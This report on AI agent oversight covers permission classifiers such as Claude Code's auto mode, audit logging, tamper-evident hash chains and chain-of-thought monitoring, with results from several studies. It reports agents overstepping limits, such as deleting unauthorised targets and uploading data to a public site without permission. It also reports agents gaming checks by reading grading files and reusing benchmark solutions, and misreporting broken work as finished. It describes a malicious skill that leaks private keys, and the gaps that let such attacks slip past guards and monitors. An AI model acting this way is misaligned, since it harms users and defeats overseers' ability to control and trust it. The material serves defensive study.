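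*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares two classifiers that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task, and bases the choice between them on the consequences of a wrong refusal. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model granted fewer unnecessary permissions but withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a few examples in its prompt, withheld at least one in 11%. The paper favours RoBERTa where the system only observes and a wrong refusal stops nothing. It favours Haiku, despite the extra permissions, where a refusal makes the task fail and the organisation needs most tasks to finish.

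In practice, p is hard to obtain. Auto mode's classifier outputs yes or no, so Anthropic sets the threshold through the wording of the instructions, and nobody can tell what probability "err on the side of blocking" corresponds to. If a guard does produce scores, they must be calibrated for the formula to work. A single threshold for all actions would also be wrong, since C_miss is much larger for a leaked password than for a deleted local branch. Hard denies are a crude way to handle this difference, because they treat a miss as so harmful that no evidence of consent could justify allowing the action.

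People who are interrupted too often stop using the guardrail. C_block also includes this harm, which does not show up in any single session. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off.

### Approval fatigue and the tester study

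Those users were avoiding the approval requests that auto mode replaces. Anthropic now says that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that they have stopped reading, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if 1 in 1,000 were unacceptable. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, which is stronger evidence of inattention to permission requests, although a plan also gives a reader more to disagree with than a single command does.

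To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research company, to do coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew that the researchers were assessing them, but not on what.

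The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

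The gap is too large to be chance, but the study favours the classifier in several ways. Anthropic designed the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a database. Programmers who could lose a week's work may read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew about the assessment, which should have made them more alert than usual, and they still approved most of the commands.

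The choice of commands probably matters more, because a clearly dangerous command unrelated to the task is easy to catch for a classifier that compares actions with the user's request. Such a command also doesn't test for the mistakes about consent that explain most of the misses at launch. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for either side in this study, so the 89% does not show how much acceptable work auto mode would have stopped in the same sessions. Performance may also have declined over long sessions because the testers who reached their fiftieth request were the ones who had clicked through quickly from the start.

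Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and people who pick auto mode may give their agents different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm in all sessions of either kind.

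### The independent test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim is clear but its limits are not. Its 128 prompts cover four kinds of work: cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, deleting stored files, deleting git branches and restarting services. The prompts vary in how precisely they state the request, how many targets the wording could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For each prompt, a fixed rule determines which targets the user has authorised. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent carried out the tasks under auto mode, in isolated containers with simulated command-line tools.

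The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 that touched an unauthorised target, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, or 20%.

| Task | Unacceptable actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Deleting stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
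| Deleting branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |

Part of the 81% comes from actions that the classifier never received. When the agent couldn't find the proper command, it often edited a project file that recorded the state of the jobs or stored files, and auto mode allows edits inside the project without a check. These edits account for 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unacceptable. Teams that keep the configuration of live systems in their project folders do face this gap. But its share of the total is partly due to the test setup, because on a real cluster an agent cannot cancel a job by deleting a line from a local file.

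The 160 actions that reached the classifier are a better measure of its judgement. It allowed 64 of the 91 unacceptable ones, or 70%, and blocked 22 of the 69 acceptable ones, or 32%. Without the stored-file tasks, which contributed the most misses, the miss rate is still 63%. Overall, the agent finished the task without touching anything unauthorised in 33% of cases with auto mode and 30% with no permission checks, a difference of about four tasks.

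Anthropic lists cleaning up old branches as a case for blocking, but auto mode let through 17 of the 22 unacceptable branch actions in this test. Ji and colleagues found that it tended to stop commands that deleted several branches at once, but rarely stopped a command that named a single branch belonging to somebody else. The command to delete payments-retry names a single branch, so it may well have gone through.

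### How the test sets differ

| Test | Where the unacceptable actions came from | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, data leaks | Anthropic generated them | 5.7% of 1,000 |
| Apollo's retest | Synthetic attacks in real sessions | 7% |
| Tester study | Clearly dangerous commands, swapped into real requests | 11% of 1,053 |
| Launch, overeager actions | Real sessions, where somebody noticed the action | 17% of 52 |
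| Ambiguous requests, calls the classifier received | An agent's own choices in simulated tasks | 70% of 91 |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | The same, with file edits | 81% of 142 |

The tests with low miss rates mostly contain actions whose danger is visible in the command, such as sending a password to an unknown address. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so the right and wrong commands might differ by one letter. In one task, the user could cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. An agent can learn the difference from the job listing, but the classifier doesn't receive it.

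The false-positive rates differ for a similar reason. Nearly all of the 10,000 calls used to measure the 0.4% rate were presumably routine, while every acceptable action in the independent test closely resembles a forbidden one. Each retry of a wrongly blocked command also counts as another false positive.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% directly with Anthropic's 17% or applying it to ordinary use. They ran one agent model once on each prompt, in April 2026, before Anthropic changed the classifier. Claude Opus judged whether each action was acceptable, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. Still, ambiguous requests are common in real work, and neither figure measures how common. Teams whose agents mostly write code in a private repository will probably see numbers closer to Anthropic's, while teams whose agents tidy up shared servers will probably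 see numbers closer to those of Ji and colleagues.

### Better evidence instead of a different threshold

Given the same information, a stricter classifier misses fewer harmful actions but raises more false alarms. Better information can reduce both. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?* with 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a project tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

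When a model had to approve or block a command from its text alone, 44% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked the command in 52% of the matching safe tasks. When the model could read the whole conversation, harm fell to 18% but false blocks rose to 62%. The researchers then ran each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and gave the model a short report of the changes. Harm fell to 8% and false blocks to 1%. Predicting the effects instead of observing them reduced harm to 4%, but false blocks were again 62% because the model remained unsure.

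With auto mode, 63% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. It blocked the crucial command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of their safe twins, so its refusals did not distinguish between the two. On SABER, a set of 682 more varied coding tasks, 14.8% ended in harm. When Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier inside Claude Code with their own system, Caper, harm fell to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden effects and to 10.0% on SABER. They ran auto mode with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier and a small Chinese model as the agent, so the results reflect auto mode's design and instructions more than the product Anthropic's customers use.

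Trial runs can't show what a command would do to a shared system on the network. Caper can undo changes inside the copy but nothing that has left it, so it cuts the copy off from the network. The command to delete payments-retry takes effect on the team's server, so in a trial run the model would get only a report of a failed connection, with no information about the colleague's tests.

### Delay and computing cost

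Wu and colleagues also measured what the guards cost to run on SABER. The agent itself cost about half a cent per task.

| Guard | Median delay per decision | Guard's cost per task | SABER tasks harmed | Hidden-effect tasks harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE, mainly handwritten rules | Under 0.01 s | Almost nothing | 15.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, a small text classifier | 0.3 s | Ran on the team's own hardware | 16.0% | 67.6% |
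| gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy | 0.6 s | $0.002 | 18.6% | 62.7% |
| TS-Guard, which scores tool calls | 3.9 s | Ran on the team's own hardware | 18.8% | 94.1% |
| Auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna | – | At most $0.055 | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper | 3.2 s | $0.014 | 6.7% | 7.8% |

The delay figure for Caper excludes its trial run, which adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Without a guard, 19.7% of the SABER tasks and 71.6% of the other tasks ended in harm. Slower guards did not reliably prevent more harm, since TS-Guard was slower than Caper and prevented almost none.

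Caper's approval model cost about two and a half times as much as the agent it was checking, mostly because the agent was very cheap. If the agent were a frontier model, the same approval model would add a much smaller fraction to the bill. The figure for auto mode is an upper bound because it doesn't account for computation reused between auto mode's two stages.

Anthropic keeps the cost down mainly through those two stages. At the launch rates, the classifier has to reason at length about only 8.5% of ordinary calls. Anthropic described the effect on cost and delay as small in its launch announcement but gave no figure. Since August 2026, the company has paid for the classifier on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so most individual users see only the delay.

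That delay can still add up in long sessions, since 200 checks at 3.2 seconds each would take almost eleven minutes. A remote classifier also has to be available. If Anthropic's servers are meant to review an action but return no verdict, for instance because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the action, so a slow server also causes false alarms.

Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests than those who don't. Some of that difference may come from the kind of team that adopts auto mode early, but waiting for a person to click "approve" can easily take an agent longer than waiting for a classifier.

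## Recording everything an agent does

Auto mode might well allow the command to delete the payments-retry branch, and the team would then need a record to find out what happened to it. Four records could exist: the agent's own account, the harness's log of model and tool calls, the operating system's record of programs, files and connections, and the log of the server that held the branch. Each can contain something the others lack, but even together they may not show who authorised the deletion.

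### Four records of one deletion

The contents of the records depend on whether the agent deleted the branch by issuing a delete command itself or by running a maintenance script from the repository.

| Record | The agent issues a delete command | The agent runs a clean-up script |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Perhaps "deleted one old branch" | Perhaps "ran the clean-up script" |
| The harness's log | The command, including the branch's name, and its output | The script's name and whatever the script printed |
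| The operating system's record | The start of the git program, with the branch's name, and a connection to the server | The same if the script calls git, otherwise only the script and the connection |
| The server's log | The deletion, its time and the account | The same |

The agent's own account consists of its closing message and its chain of thought. It is the easiest of the four to read and the only one that gives a reason for the deletion. But a model writes it, and it can be wrong. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 31 documented cases, and one disputed case, in which a model or agent presented its work as correct or finished when it was broken, incomplete, made up or harmful. They searched for such cases, so the collection does not show how common these failures are.

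The harness uses ordinary software to log each tool call as it passes through, so the log does not depend on the model's description of its work. However, the smallest unit in the log is one tool call, so a script that deletes ten branches appears as a single command. The log may also be easy to change if the harness runs under the same user account as the agent's commands. *AgentSpy* treats the model and harness together as the agent, so it counts this log as self-reported.

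The operating system handles every program start, file opening and network connection, so a recorder at that level also captures what a script does. It does not capture the purpose, so an entry showing that git contacted the server at 14:05 is the same whether or not the programmer asked for it. Encryption also usually hides the content of network traffic. If the script deletes branches through the server's web interface, the record contains the server's address but not the request. AgentSight, an earlier system that *AgentSpy* describes, recovers some of the purpose by matching each action to the model message that led to it.

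The server logs the deletion however the agent caused it, and the agent normally can't edit that log. If the server also logs downloads, its log shows that a test job fetches payments-retry every night. Knowing this would have prevented the mistake, and no record on the programmer's machine would show it. But the agent used the programmer's credentials, so the server records the deletion under the programmer's name.

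A team may also be unable to read the logs of a service it doesn't own. *AgentSpy* cites a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent had already retrieved the right data, but it uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site without permission, solely to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. Any record of who then opened that page was probably in the site's own log.

### Traces, spans and OpenTelemetry

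Engineers usually organise the harness's log as a trace. Each span in the trace, meaning the record of one operation, carries an identifier for the whole trace, one for itself and one for the span that started it. Software can use these to rebuild the order and nesting of the operations, even when the spans come from different machines. The trace of the branch task might look like this:

| Span | Started by | Time | Operation |
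|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent branch-helper | – | 14:02:50–14:05:10 | The whole task |
| chat | invoke_agent | 14:02:51–14:03:00 | The model requests a list of branches |
| execute_tool shell | invoke_agent | 14:03:01–14:03:02 | The listing command runs |
| chat | invoke_agent | 14:03:03–14:04:58 | The model requests the deletion |
| execute_tool shell | invoke_agent | 14:05:00–14:05:02 | The delete command runs |

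A program emits spans only if somebody has added code to emit them. The server's log could be part of the same trace only if the harness sent the trace identifier with its request and the server stored that identifier.

OpenTelemetry publishes conventions, or agreed names for spans and their details, so that a team can read records from several companies' agents in one place. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for creating an agent and another for running one, with fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers a single call to a model, which returns either a reply or a request to use a tool. Some products already use these names. According to Honeycomb, which sells observability software, Claude Code can emit OpenTelemetry data and fills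 in many of the fields itself, including the conversation and the tool.

The conventions are still changing. An earlier design recorded every message as a separate event. Long conversations then produced large numbers of events that were hard to search, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Later versions added details of tool calls, conventions for the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect models to tools), and a rule that each tool's span must include the tool's name. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* reports that the project moved the AI conventions out of its main collection in June 2026. TrueFoundry (2026), a company that sells software for running AI models, found that as of 21 August the conventions had no official release in their new location and were still marked "Development".

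OpenTelemetry renamed the field for the model's provider in version 1.37, but it tells existing tools on version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old names unless the user opts in to the new ones. Two agents in the same company may therefore record the same fact under different names, and an incident investigator who searches for only one name would miss the other agent's records.

A trace can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still contain very little, because the only details they require for every agent run are the name of the operation and the provider. The chat history, which includes the programmer's instruction, and the developer's instructions to the model are both optional and off by default. Privacy and storage costs are good reasons for that default, but a team that keeps it might see that an agent ran a shell command at 14:05 without seeing what the programmer had asked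 for. The conventions also list the fields that matter for sampling, which means keeping some traces and discarding the rest. Sampling works well for measuring response times, but the discarded traces may include the one that recorded the deletion.

### AgentSpy

*AgentSpy* tests how much recording at the operating-system level adds. The system starts a small virtual machine from a fixed image and installs what the task needs. It then starts recording the system calls made by the agent's user account and by every program the agent starts, leaving out some very frequent calls. A second tool logs the network traffic so that AgentSpy can match IP addresses to host names. When the agent finishes, AgentSpy copies the records out of the machine and analyses them with fixed rules rather than a language model.

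The developers ran 77 tasks from SkillsBench, a collection covering software engineering, mathematics, security and other work. Each task comes with tests that check the result and with skills, which are folders of instructions and helper scripts. The developers used OpenAI's Codex harness to run each task three times with each of three models released in July and August 2026: GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash.

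In one task, the agent has to find the invented entries in a bibliography. During one run, it executed a few lines of code, which the harness logged as a single action. The system calls show that this code connected 35 times to Crossref, a registry of academic publications, to look up seven titles. The agent also started a script to search Google Scholar. The log contains the command and an error message, and the system calls confirm that the script never contacted any host.

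The developers also built a malicious example to show what a harness's log can miss. They added a line to the bibliography skill that tells the agent to refresh a cache with a script, and the script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server. The harness's log contains one successful command, while the system calls show a program opening a private key and then connecting to the outside server.

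To compare runs, AgentSpy counts the commands, files and hosts in each run and turns the counts into shares. For two runs a and b, with p(r) as the share of resource r, the similarity for each type of resource is:

similarity = Σ min(pₐ(r), p_b(r)) ÷ Σ max(pₐ(r), p_b(r))

Suppose one run makes three-quarters of its connections to the team's server and a quarter to a package registry, while another run splits its connections equally between the two. The minimums sum to 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the maximums to 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, so the similarity is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. AgentSpy averages this similarity over commands, files and hosts. A run that resembles the others much less than they resemble each other is a good candidate for inspection.

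In 92.2% of comparisons, groups of three runs of one task were more similar than groups that included another task. This was a fairly easy test, because the developers picked the other task as the one whose skills differed most from the first task's.

The more interesting results come from runs that succeeded. For 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two reviewers read AgentSpy's reports on these and flagged a combination if any of its three runs showed the behaviour in question:

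| Behaviour | Combinations flagged, of 88 |
|---|---|
| Activity unrelated to the task | 16 |
| – Contacted a service the task didn't call for | 8 |
| – Read the files that grade the task | 6 |
| – Explored the surrounding machine | 5 |
| Reached the result without the skill's guidance | 15 |
| – Ignored some or all of the skill's files | 14 |
| – Reused the benchmark's own scripted solution | 2 |

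The subtotals overlap. All six cases of reading the grading files, and both cases of reusing the scripted solution, involved the DeepSeek model.

These figures measure what the tests missed, but the harness's log may have shown much of the same behaviour. In one flagged run, the agent searched DuckDuckGo for suspicious titles, and the search command is also in the harness's log. Whether that search was "unrelated" is debatable too, since the agent ran it after Crossref had returned no exact match. The reviewers turned to the harness's log when they couldn't tell what the agent was trying to do. The study therefore supports keeping both records, but it doesn't measure how often the system calls reveal something missing from the harness's log.

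AgentSpy also has rules that raise alerts for four kinds of event: reading credentials, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining privileges, and contacting hosts that are not on the task's list. The developers tested the rules with an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and one malicious skill for each of five types of attack. The agent carried out the harmful instruction in 18 of 25 runs, and the rules caught 14 of those. They raised no alert in the other 7 runs or in 25 runs without the harmful instruction. In all four misses, a script added a malicious address to the project's git settings. No rule applied because the change stayed inside the workspace and the agent never sent anything to the address.

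Deleting payments-retry would probably raise no alert either, because Git would contact the team's own server, which any list of permitted hosts for this task would have to include. AgentSpy would record the deletion, but somebody would have to look for it.

Recording did not noticeably slow the agents down. The developers ran 12 tasks ten times with the monitoring tools and ten times without, and found no significant difference in running time on any task. However, they could have detected only a large effect, because they did so few runs and the running times varied so much.

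Much of this depends on the virtual machine. Since the machine holds one agent and one task, everything under the agent's account belongs to that task. On a programmer's laptop, an agent usually runs under the programmer's own account, alongside an editor, a browser and perhaps other agents, so somebody would have to separate the agent's system calls from theirs. Work that the agent hands to a service already running on the laptop could fall outside the recorded programs. AgentSpy also lets harmful actions run to completion to record them, which is acceptable only on a disposable machine. Even a disposable machine contains only local damage, so if it held working credentials for the team's server, payments-retry would really disappear.

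The record also omits some of what an agent does. To keep the logs manageable, AgentSpy leaves out certain frequent calls, most of which operate on a file that is already open. The record shows that the agent opened a file for writing but not what it wrote.

### From actions to authority

If the team has all four records and they agree, it knows that git deleted payments-retry at 14:05 from the programmer's machine, with the programmer's credentials. But it may not know whether the programmer or an agent issued the command, whether the task allowed it, or whether anybody approved it.

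Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for this gap in published descriptions of agents. They reviewed 63 public documents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. For each one, they recorded how clearly it described the parts of the system that let people check and correct an agent:

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly |
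|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Traces or other records of its actions | 37 | 23 |
| The limits of its authority | 17 | 38 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

More than twice as many documents gave a clear description of traces as gave one of the limits of the agent's authority. A single coder produced the counts, and Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample is not representative. Many of the papers are about something else, such as a new benchmark, and their writers had no reason to discuss complaints or repairs. Companies may also have controls that they don't publish. The review is therefore only weak evidence about what deployed agents lack,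 though it is good evidence about what an outsider can find out.

Shi and DiFranzo use code repositories as one of their examples, and it fits the branch case closely. A repository keeps an excellent history of changes, but credentials show only what was technically possible, not what the task permitted. They propose that a record of an action should connect the original request, the scope of the permission, the relevant policy, the tool call, the data involved, the time, and any validation or escalation. Four questions about payments-retry show what is usually missing:

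| Question | What the ordinary records contain | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The programmer's account | The agent's identifier and version, its model and the session |
| For whom? | The programmer's account again | The person who delegated the task, and the team responsible for the agent |
| Under what permission? | Credentials that allow deletion | The instruction, and the policy in force at that moment |
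| With whose approval? | Often nothing | The guardrail's verdict, or the person who approved and what that person was shown |

A good time to fill in some of these fields is before the agent starts. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose that the system first record the agent's goals, constraints, permissions, settings and policies, and later add every human approval, override and correction. In their example of an agent that answers customers' email, the system logs who must approve a message, when, and through which channel. The example is an illustration, and they have not tested the framework.

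Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten permission requests, so a record that the programmer clicked "approve" is weak evidence that the programmer considered the branch. If the record also includes the text of the request, a reader can at least check whether the programmer was told that payments-retry was on the shared server.

### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a label that connects an action to the agent that took it. To answer the question about payments-retry, the team needs separate identifiers for the agent as a product or configuration, the session, and the single action.

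OpenTelemetry covers the first two with fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation's identifier. The version matters because an agent can keep its name while its developer replaces the model, the instructions or the tools. If two programmers each use "branch-helper", the team can tell whose agent deleted the branch only from the session identifier. These fields don't establish who delegated the task, what the agent was permitted to do or who approved a step, so a team has to record that separately.

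These labels are also weak evidence by themselves, since any program can write any name in a text field. The server has to verify an identifier before relying on it. The simplest way is to give the agent its own account, or a temporary credential tied to the programmer that expires with the task. The server's log would then show both the agent and the person it was working for, and the team could withdraw the agent's access without locking out the programmer. Shi and DiFranzo point to work on authenticated delegation, which treats an agent's authority as limited, auditable and revocable. On this view, a person's general request does not authorise every step the agent takes to fulfil it.

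The action identifier is mainly for people who never used the agent. The colleague whose tests failed has no access to the programmer's session and shouldn't need it. If the server's deletion notice included a reference number, she could ask the responsible team about that event, and they could find the matching entries in their records. Shi and DiFranzo want every version of the record to use the same identifier, whether it is for developers, auditors or the people affected, so that later explanations still refer to the original event.

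An identifier can also go missing at a handover. If the programmer's agent passes the clean-up to a second agent, the log may record only the second. The log would also need to identify the first agent and, through it, the programmer.

### A tamper-evident log with three entries

A record is of little use in a dispute if somebody could have edited it. One common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length, and a small change in the text produces a different value. Ng and colleagues define an agent's trajectory as a series of entries, each with a type k, a time t, some content p and a hash h. As printed, their formula would include an entry's own hash in its calculation, which is impossible, so the sensible reading is:

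hᵢ = H(kᵢ, tᵢ, pᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The hash of each entry therefore covers the hash of the entry before it. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A toy function is enough to show how the chain works:

1. Add up the positions in the alphabet of all the letters in the type and content (a is 1, z is 26).
2. Add the time as a number, so that 14:03 counts as 1403.
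3. Add seven times the previous hash, or zero for the first entry.
4. Keep the last three digits.

| Entry | Type and content | Time | Letters + time | + 7 × previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call: list branches | 14:03 | 220 + 1403 = 1623 | 1623 + 0 = 1623 | 623 |
| 2 | Tool call: delete payments-retry | 14:05 | 340 + 1405 = 1745 | 1745 + 4361 = 6106 | 106 |
| 3 | Tool result: deleted | 14:05 | 212 + 1405 = 1617 | 1617 + 742 = 2359 | 359 |

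If somebody later changes the second entry to "delete payments-test", its letters add up to 318 and its hash comes out as 084 instead of the stored 106. The forger can replace the stored hash with 084, but then the third entry's hash should be 205, and the log has 359. Removing the second entry can be detected in the same way, because the third entry's hash should then be 978.

A forger who can write to the whole log could recalculate every hash from the altered entry onwards, producing a consistent chain that ends in 205. Cutting off the last entries also leaves a consistent chain. The team can detect either change only if it has kept a copy of the latest hash somewhere the forger can't reach, such as another machine. That copy, 359, won't match the hash at the end of the altered log.

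The chain can also protect the record of what the agent was permitted to do. If the first entry contains the policy in force, nobody can loosen the policy after an incident and claim that the deletion was allowed all along.

However, a hash chain does not reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent runs the clean-up script, the harness writes three entries: the listing, the script's name and a message that the script finished. Every hash is correct, but payments-retry does not appear in the log. The chain also does not check whether an entry is true, so a false success message stays in the log exactly as the harness received it.

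A missing event can be found only by comparing the log with a separate record. In this case, the server's log has a deletion at 14:05, and the harness's log has no matching delete command. Toyoda and colleagues likewise compared each control's record of its decisions with the record from a separate sensor in the kernel.

### The evidence chain

Ng and colleagues propose that the harness use this record to determine whether a task is finished. Most harnesses accept the agent's statement that it is done. Under the proposal, the people who set a task also specify what evidence would prove it complete, and the harness accepts the work only once that evidence is in the trajectory.

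The proposal depends on distinguishing hard evidence from soft evidence. An entry is hard evidence for a claim if a fixed procedure can use it and some outside reference to accept or reject the claim without relying on the model. Hard evidence includes the results of a test run or of looking up a legal citation in a database. The agent's statement that the tests passed and its chain of thought are soft evidence. An evidence chain is a selection of entries from the trajectory that contains hard evidence for every requirement. Because the entries come from a hash chain, anyone checking them can detect later changes.

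In their worked example, an agent fixes a bug. The evidence chain has four entries:

- the change to the file, compared with the earlier version
- the command that ran the developers' tests
- the tests' output and exit code, a number that programs return when they finish
- the commit, which links the changed file to the test result

The harness accepts the fix if the commit exists, the exit code is 0, meaning success, and the change is not empty.

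For the branch task, the team could require that an approval entry name each remote branch before it is deleted, and that copies of the server's branch list from before and after the task differ only by the approved branches. A short program could check both requirements. If a script deleted payments-retry without approval, the program would catch it because the branch would be missing from the second list, even though the script's name and output gave no sign of the deletion.

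By then the branch would already be gone. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that an evidence requirement does not prevent a destructive action, and that preventing one requires a permission, a sandbox or a person's approval beforehand. The check also covers only what somebody thought to require. No program could establish from these entries that nobody needed payments-retry.

The team examined 32 cases in which a model or agent wrongly presented its work as correct or finished, and identified the minimum evidence that would have exposed each problem. That evidence was a citation check in 8 cases, a captured log in 8, a test run in 7, a person's approval in 5, the state of an outside system in 3, and a screenshot in 1. Simple checks could therefore have caught a wide range of failures. But the researchers chose each check knowing what had gone wrong, which a developer writing requirements in advance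 can't know.

Most agent systems already keep some record of their work. Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 systems and found that 11 kept tools' outputs, 9 kept file changes and 7 kept structured logs. Only two documented a rule that work must pass a check before it counts as complete. These were GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which relies largely on the tests that developers have set up for their project, and OSWorld, which is a benchmark rather than a product.

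Hard evidence can still support a wrong conclusion. Ng and colleagues cite a study of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of apparently correct fixes failed when researchers ran the developers' full set of tests. The two SkillsBench tasks in which the DeepSeek model reused the benchmark's scripted solution are harder to catch, because every test passed and an evidence chain built on test results would have accepted the work. The chain could also require that the agent never opened the solution or the grading files, which a program could check using *AgentSpy*'s record of opened files, again without relying on the model.

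## Seeing the agent's reasoning and internal state

Even a complete record of an agent's actions can fit more than one explanation. Suppose the team's policy requires the agent to ask before it deletes a remote branch. The agent might have deleted payments-retry because it misread the policy and took "tidy up" as permission, or it might have understood the policy and ignored it to finish the job. The command, the system calls and the server's log would be identical in both cases. The team needs to know which one happened, because clearer wording would probably prevent a misreading but not a deliberate violation.

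### Kalman's definition of observability

Control theory has an exact test for whether outside measurements reveal the inside of a system. The engineer Rudolf Kalman published it around 1960. In its simplest form, it applies to a linear system that changes in steps:

x(t + 1) = A·x(t)

y(t) = C·x(t)

- x is the system's state, a list of n numbers.
- A is a matrix that determines how the state changes from one step to the next.
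- y is what an observer can measure, and C is a matrix that determines how the measurement depends on the state.

The system is observable if somebody who knows A and C can work out the starting state from a finite series of measurements. This is possible exactly when the matrix made by stacking C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others.

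Take a system with two variables, in which the observer measures only the first. The first variable halves at each step and the second never changes:

x₁(t + 1) = 0.5·x₁(t)

x₂(t + 1) = x₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t)

Here C is [1 0] and CA is [0.5 0]. The second row is half the first, so the rank is 1 and the system is not observable. The measurements are 4, 2, 1 and so on whether the system starts at (4, 3) or (4, −3). A longer record would not help, because x₂ never affects the measurements.

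If the second variable influences the first, so that x₁(t + 1) = 0.5·x₁(t) + x₂(t), CA becomes [0.5 1] and the rank rises to 2. The measurements begin 4, 5 from the starting state (4, 3) and 4, −1 from (4, −3). In the first case, the observer can calculate x₂ as 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.

If x₂ stands for an agent's aim, part of the comparison holds. When two aims would lead to the same actions in every recorded situation, even a complete record of actions cannot show which one the agent has. Only a situation where the two aims lead to different actions can distinguish them. For instance, if the programmer explained the policy again, an agent that had misread it would probably start asking first, while one that had ignored it might not.

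The comparison fails mathematically because Kalman's test requires a linear system with known equations. Nobody has such equations for a language model's aims, or knows whether an aim corresponds to any fixed quantity inside the model, so no rank condition can establish that an agent's aims can be inferred from its actions.

The theory also suggests fixing this by measuring something else. If the observer could also measure x₂ directly, the first system would become observable. For an agent, the extra measurement could be its chain of thought or the numbers inside the model, though neither is as dependable as a sensor that reads x₂.

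### Chain-of-thought monitoring

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags anything that looks suspicious or harmful. Developers can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or review it in more depth. The monitor is usually another language model.

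In the branch example, the agent might reason, "These branches have not changed for ninety days, so they are the ones the user means." That would suggest it misread the instruction. If it instead reasoned, "The policy says to ask first, but the user is away and I can finish without asking," that would suggest it knowingly broke the policy. A monitor that read either sentence before the command ran could also stop the deletion.

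Unlike auto mode's judge, a chain-of-thought monitor reads the agent's reasoning, which provides evidence about the agent's intent but could also sway the monitor.

Reading a model's reasoning can also take less work than checking its output. OpenAI argued this in 2025 about detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its trainers score a task instead of doing the task. A person can hardly check 10,000 lines of complex code for such a trick, but the model may have described it in its chain of thought.

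How much a developer can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring depends on two claims. The model must lack dangerous capabilities when it works without a chain of thought, and a monitor must be able to detect any dangerous capabilities that the chain of thought makes possible. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) sets out both claims as parts of a safety argument. Measurements since 2025 raise doubts about both.

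### What models leave out

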